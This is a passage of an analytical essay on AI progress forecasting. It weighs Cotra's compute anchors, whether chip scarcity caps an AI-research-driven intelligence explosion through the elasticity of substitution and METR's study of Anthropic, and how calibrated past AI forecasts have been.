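Some of the anchors can be roughly compared with the computation developers have already used. Grok 4, the largest run with a public estimate, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, five years after Cotra's report. If algorithms improved threefold a year over that time, this is equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. If they improved tenfold a year, which was Anson Ho's best guess in 2026, it is equivalent to 5 × 10³¹. Both figures exceed the median of the lifetime anchor, and the higher one also exceeds the short-horizon anchor.

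Cotra associated transformative AI with world economic growth of about 30% a year, and growth has been nowhere near that. The lifetime anchor therefore looks too low, although she gave it a long upper tail and only 5% of the weight. The absence of such growth doesn't count against the higher anchors.

Alexander also considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are still not human-level. But Cotra's horizon is the length of a training example, not the length of the tasks the trained model can do. She suggested that skills learned over short horizons might carry over to long ones. Current models learn mostly from next-token prediction and problems a computer can check quickly, yet the best complete software tasks that take a person about a working week. If that continues, the short-horizon anchor could turn out to be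 the best of the six.

Even when people agree that human-level AI exists, its training run will show only that the compute it used was enough, and a smaller run might have worked too. Comparing the run with Cotra's table will also require estimating how much compute it would have needed with 2020 methods. By 2030, that estimate will differ by five orders of magnitude depending on whether methods are assumed to have improved threefold or tenfold a year. Some of the system's ability may also come from the computation it does when answering, which none of the anchors includes. The evolution anchor is the hardest to check, since developers would have a reason to use 10⁴¹ FLOP only if every method needing less compute had failed.

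## Whether scarce chips cap the speed of automated AI research

Tom Davidson's 2023 model gave earlier dates than Cotra's because it included AI systems speeding up AI research. If such systems could do all of that research, a company could run them in enormous numbers, and each improvement they found would help them find the next. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion if it needs no extra hardware. The main objection is that testing new ideas takes chips, and sales of AI compute grow only about 2.5-fold a year. Beyond some point, extra AI researchers would just be waiting for chips to run their experiments.

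### The share of work that stays slow

Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 50 on thinking and programming and 50 waiting for experiments. AI that does the thinking and programming ten times faster shortens the project to 55 days, a speed-up of 1.8. AI that does them instantly shortens it to 50 days, a speed-up of 2. In general, if a share s of the work cannot go faster, the largest possible speed-up is 1/s, a rule known as Amdahl's law.

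The arithmetic is certain, but the share of research time spent waiting for experiments can change. Researchers with unlimited help could also cut the waiting time by designing smaller experiments and stopping failing ones early.

Data on programming at Anthropic show how hard it is to apply the rule. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, analysed the company's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If half of their time had gone on other work, and that work were a strict bottleneck, even instant coding could only have doubled their output of code. Either the other work sped up too, or people wrote code they would not have bothered with before, or the code became wordier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Assuming that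 the new code is as good and as concise as the old, Kwa found that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output under every standard model.

### The ceiling in the production function

Economists describe how far one input can replace another with a production function. For AI research it reads

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is the quantity of chips for research, L is research labour by people and AI systems, and α is the weight on chips. All three quantities Y, K and L start at 1. The parameter ρ measures how well labour can stand in for chips. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and at ρ = −1 the formula turns into Amdahl's law, with α as the share of work that stays slow.

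If ρ is below zero, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the formula approaches

Y_max = α^(1/ρ) · K

If ρ is zero or higher, Y grows without limit. So whether there is a ceiling depends only on the sign of ρ, though its height depends on the value of ρ. The table gives the pace of progress with chips held fixed and α = 0.5.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
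|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| −0.5 | 2.3× | 3.8× | 4.0× | 4× |
| −0.2 | 2.8× | 10× | 20× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 3.0× | 18× | 66× | 1,024× |
| 0 | 3.2× | 32× | 316× | No ceiling |

The height of the ceiling is also sensitive to α, the weight on chips. At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is about 6× if α is 0.7 and about 410× if α is 0.3.

The ceiling limits the speed of progress, not the level AI can reach. It is proportional to K, so a company that doubles its research chips doubles its ceiling. With a fixed number of chips, progress would fall below the maximum speed over time, because new ideas get harder to find and each one takes more experiments than the last.

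### Attempts to measure ρ

Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling on research speed between about 2× and 100× the current pace. Epoch AI used a figure for US manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, or a ceiling of five or six times the current pace. It argued that this would end a software-driven acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold, but acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of ρ for AI research itself.

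In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily AI companies can replace researchers with chips, using the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, so a company that can easily make this replacement should have bought many more chips per researcher. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures the strength of this response. If salaries rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, the company uses about σ% more compute per researcher. The parameter ρ in the production function equals 1 − 1/σ, so when σ is below 1, ρ is negative and a fixed supply of compute puts a ceiling on research speed.

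When Whitfill and Wu counted all research compute, they estimated σ at 2.58, which means ρ is about 0.6 and there is no ceiling. They then counted only the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. This gave an estimate of −0.10 for σ, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments, so the ceiling is the current pace. The same 27 yearly observations therefore support either no limit or the strictest possible one, depending on how compute is counted.

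The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on The Information's report on OpenAI's 2024 spending. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming a constant number of large experiments, which could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their headcounts do not separate researchers from other staff, and many of the salaries come from job postings and similar sources.

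Even the split at OpenAI in 2024 is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs of released models took only a minority of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute that year, and that most of it went to experiments and other unreleased work. The Information's "training" category may include many experimental runs, which would explain part of the difference. If Epoch AI is right, a company short of chips for experiments would gain little by cancelling its final runs. If those runs took a fifth of research compute, for example, cancelling all of them would leave only 25% more for everything else. To get more than that, the company would have to take chips from paying customers or buy more.

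Recent work has not settled whether scarce chips would cap the speed of automated AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves them out of its model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between chips used for experiments, for running AI researchers, and for training new models, and a shortage of any of them could slow progress. Adding AI researchers also uses scarce chips that experiments and training need.

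### Davidson's case for a distant ceiling

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note for the research group Forethought, Davidson accepted that there might be a ceiling but argued that it was probably far off. Economists usually estimate ρ from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold. An intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. The estimates also cover only increases in the number of workers, while AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. In one survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would speed up sixfold if every researcher were as good as the best one instead of the median one.

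Davidson also argued that a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments as algorithms improve. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Sceptics reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and that efficiency gains do not increase their number because the largest models grow along with the gains. Davidson answered that the largest runs had grown faster than the supply of chips for a decade, so the world could run fewer such experiments, yet algorithmic progress had not slowed.

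This is good evidence against the strictest limit, under which fewer large experiments should have slowed progress. It is weaker evidence against a value such as −0.5, because the number of researchers also rose during that decade and could have made up for part of the loss.

Davidson based his own range for ρ, −0.2 to 0, mostly on which ceilings he found believable. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, he found it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold. He also doubted any ceiling below thirtyfold, and a ceiling of about thirtyfold corresponds to ρ = −0.2. The formula only restates his judgement about the ceiling in terms of ρ, so it provides no independent support for it. He concluded that chips were unlikely to block an explosion early on but could do so after a few orders of magnitude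 of progress. He gave a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow by at least five orders of magnitude within a year without new hardware.

He also thought that values between −0.2 and 0 would give similar results until labour had grown about 100,000-fold. In the table, the results seem to diverge sooner. With 1,000 times the labour, progress is 10 times as fast at −0.2 and 32 times as fast at 0.

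### Reasons to expect an early limit

People who expect chips to matter soon point out that speeding up labour speeds up overall progress by less. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineering work has sped up by 1.6×, but that this has sped up AI progress by only 1.15× to 1.2×. The effect is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to algorithmic progress alongside experiments, and algorithmic progress is only one source of better AI.

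Whitfill and Wu argue that if σ is below 1, labour eventually stops mattering, and progress can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one easier to find. If that were true, a fixed team of human researchers could also have produced an explosion, which they consider implausible.

Even without a ceiling, progress accelerates only if AI labour grows fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of a ratio, r, that compares the two. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, and their central estimates for three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. These are close enough to 1 that even a mild shortage of chips could matter.

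### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence of how AI labour affects a real company's progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

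Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. The index covers well-specified tasks, and models are nearing the maximum scores on its tests, so its link to broader ability is uncertain.

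METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR's result surprised some people who had expected small gains. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15× to 1.3× this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

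Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what the doubling implies for labour. If training compute and algorithms used to contribute equally to growth, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double. Cotra used a range of two to three times. She assumed that labour and experiments matter equally and that ρ is zero, so labour must rise by the square of the gain in algorithmic progress, or 4 to 9 times. Since faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster, she thought the increase in labour might now be about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

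The production function shows how much labour each value of ρ would require, with chips fixed and α = 0.5.

| Speed-up in algorithmic progress | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4× | 4.5× | 5.8× | Unlimited labour |
| 3× | 9× | 12× | 42× | Impossible |

A labour gain of 10 to 12 times fits both ρ = 0, which has no ceiling, and ρ = −0.2, which has a ceiling of 32×. The two curves are too close together at this stage for any such estimate to distinguish them. The study seems more informative about ρ = −1, because a tripling would exceed the ceiling for that value, but only if Anthropic's supply of chips for experiments grew no faster than before.

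Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the company's compute for experiments probably did grow faster. Researchers who produce more ideas need more chips to test them, so a company whose staff became more productive would have a strong incentive to expand its research compute to match. Tadepalli uses a formula proposed by Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour rises fourfold and compute stays fixed, progress speeds up 2.1-fold. If both rise fourfold, progress speeds up fourfold, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by this 55% gives AI a share of about 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because compute for experiments is a separate quantity.

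It is not known whether Anthropic expanded its research compute that much. Chips are scarce, and the company may not have been able to buy or reassign enough of them. Cotra's and Tadepalli's formulas also assume a ρ of zero, so neither calculation could have revealed a ceiling on research speed.

The height of the ceiling limits how far the acceleration can compound. Cotra points out that if it does compound, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. If algorithmic progress is already two to three times faster than before, a ceiling of 4× leaves room for at most one more doubling unless the supply of chips speeds up, while a ceiling of 32× leaves room for three or four. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which is the study's most direct evidence on this question. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks,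 along with most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The published version includes no verification of how Anthropic divided its compute, and midway through the study the company dropped a planned check of the split between capabilities and safety.

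## How often results fell outside forecasters' stated ranges

Davidson's thirtyfold ceiling on research speed came from his sense of what was believable, and other limits on AI progress rest on similar judgements. Forecasters often state such judgements as ranges. The ends of a 90% range are soft limits, since the forecaster expects the result to fall outside them one time in ten. A single miss therefore proves little, but anyone can count the misses across many ranges.

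Forecasters are calibrated if results fall inside their 90% ranges about 90% of the time and the misses are split fairly evenly between too high and too low. Their ranges must also be narrow enough to be useful, since a prediction that a test score will fall between 0% and 100% is never wrong but tells the reader nothing. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

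In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers about 30 questions. For half of them, he asked for the probability of an event, and for the other half, a low and a high value that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. He offered to remind participants of their answers every January from 2026 to 2030. He was concerned about overconfidence because many people he spoke to had firm opinions about AI's future, and he thought they would have been just as confident five years earlier and completely wrong.

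A calibrated reader who gives 15 90% ranges should expect one or two misses. About 6% of calibrated readers would miss four or more by bad luck, and about 1% would miss five or more. Five misses would be good evidence of overconfidence, but only if the questions are independent, because one unexpectedly strong model could push a dozen answers out of range at once.

### Forecasts for 2025

Around the turn of 2025, 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025 in a survey by the website AI Digest. Epoch AI reviewed the survey a year later. Most respondents had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents could add an 80% range to each forecast, and depending on the question, 35–39% gave a valid one.

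| Question (end of 2025) | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 129 of 149 (87%) |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 88% | 80.9% | 127 of 146 (87%) |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% | 91 of 130 (70%) |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% | 109 of 127 (86%) |
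| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 101 of 132 (77%) |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 64 of 111 (58%) |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 81 of 111 (73%) |

Of the 906 ranges, 702 (77%) contained the result, close to the 80% that respondents had stated. But the ranges for three benchmarks were slightly too wide, while those for revenue were much too narrow. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing its review, so the count for that question may be based on the lower score.

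Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. They reasoned that developers trained their models specifically for it and that benchmark scores usually climb quickly once they pass the midpoint. Epoch AI thought these arguments were sound and could not fully explain the shortfall, since models had collectively solved 87% of the problems in its own tests. Respondents underestimated scores on Cybench. Some ignored the existing trend, and others thought developers would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

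The revenue forecasts started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion. Respondents usually assumed at most threefold growth, which would have given only $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

A few respondents also forecast RE-Bench scores above the highest possible average. Each of the benchmark's seven tasks has a maximum score, and these maximums average 1.82. The survey's background information listed all seven.

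### The 2022 tournament

Older forecasts did worse on AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some experts in a relevant field and others superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate predictions. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they made their forecasts between June and October, just before ChatGPT came out. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

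| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A 90% range leaves a 5% chance on each side, so the Olympiad result would have fallen outside the superforecasters' range. The experts were less surprised, but they also expected slower progress on all four measures.

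Both groups made the opposite mistake about green technology, overestimating its progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 for superforecasters and $3.50 for experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. A rule such as "experts are always too cautious" would therefore have failed on the same set of questions.

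Across the 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. These rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat the trend rule. Accuracy on these questions had no clear relation to people's views on risks by 2100, so a good short-term record is little help in deciding whose long-term limits to trust.

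### Todd's review and its choice of questions

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In August 2025 he predicted that models would score 32% on the maths benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most others on the same panel. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He expected 23% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, but models had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the total was already $100 billion in July 2026.

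The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem, in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

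Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. He could not tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about benchmark scores in percentage points, although at a steady pace of progress, a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as long as one from 10% to 20%.

Todd's evidence for underestimation is good, but his review probably exaggerates how general it was. Most of the forecasts concern revenue or benchmarks with answers a computer can check, and developers train most heavily on tasks of that second kind. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment. The AI Digest respondents also predicted FrontierMath's 2025 result almost exactly, months before Todd forecast a lower score for a year later. Todd gave ranges for five of his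 own forecasts. Three results fell inside those ranges and two were far above, but five forecasts are too few to show much about his calibration.

The date of a review also affects which errors it finds. A forecast for December 2026 that is too low fails as soon as AI passes it, but one that is too high cannot fail until the year is over. A review written in October will therefore find more forecasts that were too low. For example, Todd concedes that his median forecast of $225 billion for the leading developers' revenue at the end of 2026 may be too high, but it was not yet a miss.

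In January 2026 Cotra predicted that by December the best model would have a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours on METR's software tasks, with a 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. In March, after a model reached about 12 hours, she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead. By November the best models could finish about a working week's worth of work, close to the top of her January range and well short of her revised guess. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is rough.

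### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Bold public claims about AI have tended to overestimate its progress. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists this as missed, along with Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. As of September 2026 it had settled five forecasts, and only one, an Olympiad gold medal for AI by 2025, had come true. The site tracks the loudest predictions, so its sample leans towards exaggeration. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review, also found that most of the predictions it checked had overestimated AI, and notes that people who expect impressive results soon are more likely to make notable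 predictions.

Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months usually took six to 18.

The most detailed forecast of rapid progress is "AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence within about two and a half years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared its numbers with events and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70–90% and used 75% as a working figure. At 75%, nine months of progress in the scenario takes a year.

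The average depends on which predictions are included and how they are weighted. In February, averaging by category gave 58–66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%. The August version dropped older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of these was for SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario's forecast was a rise from 72% to 85% and the best model got 74.5%. Some of the apparent improvement from February to August may come from the change in method.

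The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year by September 2026. That month, Anthropic's was about $65 billion a year, according to Todd. The biggest error was about how much AI would matter to the American public. AI's importance to them had hardly changed in the survey the scenario's forecasters had chosen. The prediction that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026 also appears to have failed.

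The assessment of the pace of "AI 2027" changed again in November, after METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR's estimates are right, AI's speed-up of AI progress was five months ahead of the scenario. In August, that speed-up had been among the measures furthest behind schedule. But Naam found that the scenario's task lengths were more than 100 times those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work, at 80% success. A single percentage for the scenario's pace therefore hides large errors in both directions.

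### Why many wrong forecasts can be one mistake

The four AI results in the 2022 tournament all depended on how fast language models improved, so the four misses may be little more evidence against the superforecasters than a single miss. The superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000 if the results had been independent, but if the same burst of progress caused all four, the chance of the whole set could be as high as 2.3%, the probability of the least likely one.

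Errors by different people overlap in the same way. Suppose the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of c. The average of N forecasts is then only as accurate as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)c)

independent ones. For the 111 people who gave a range for AI revenue, a correlation of 0.1 makes them worth about nine independent forecasters, and a correlation of 0.5 makes them worth two. Averaging removes the mistakes that people make separately, which is why the median helped in the tournament, but it keeps the mistakes they share. The 906 ranges in the AI Digest survey likewise faced only seven results.

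In the same survey, forecasts shifted together after one piece of news. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it.

Forecasters who share data and models are especially likely to revise their forecasts together. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo brought his median date forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Lifland moved his date by a similar amount, and both did so largely because of the same METR measurements.

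In August the group estimated the date with three methods, based on task length, coding speed-up and revenue, and Kokotajlo treated their close agreement as a reason for more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. The forecasters still gave very different 80% ranges for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 to April 2030, Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070.

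After METR's report on Anthropic, all the forecasters expected the next milestone, an AI that could replace a company's best human researchers, to arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish, had previously given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. If METR has overestimated how much of Anthropic's speed-up comes from AI, as Tadepalli argues, that error will probably make all the new forecasts too early.
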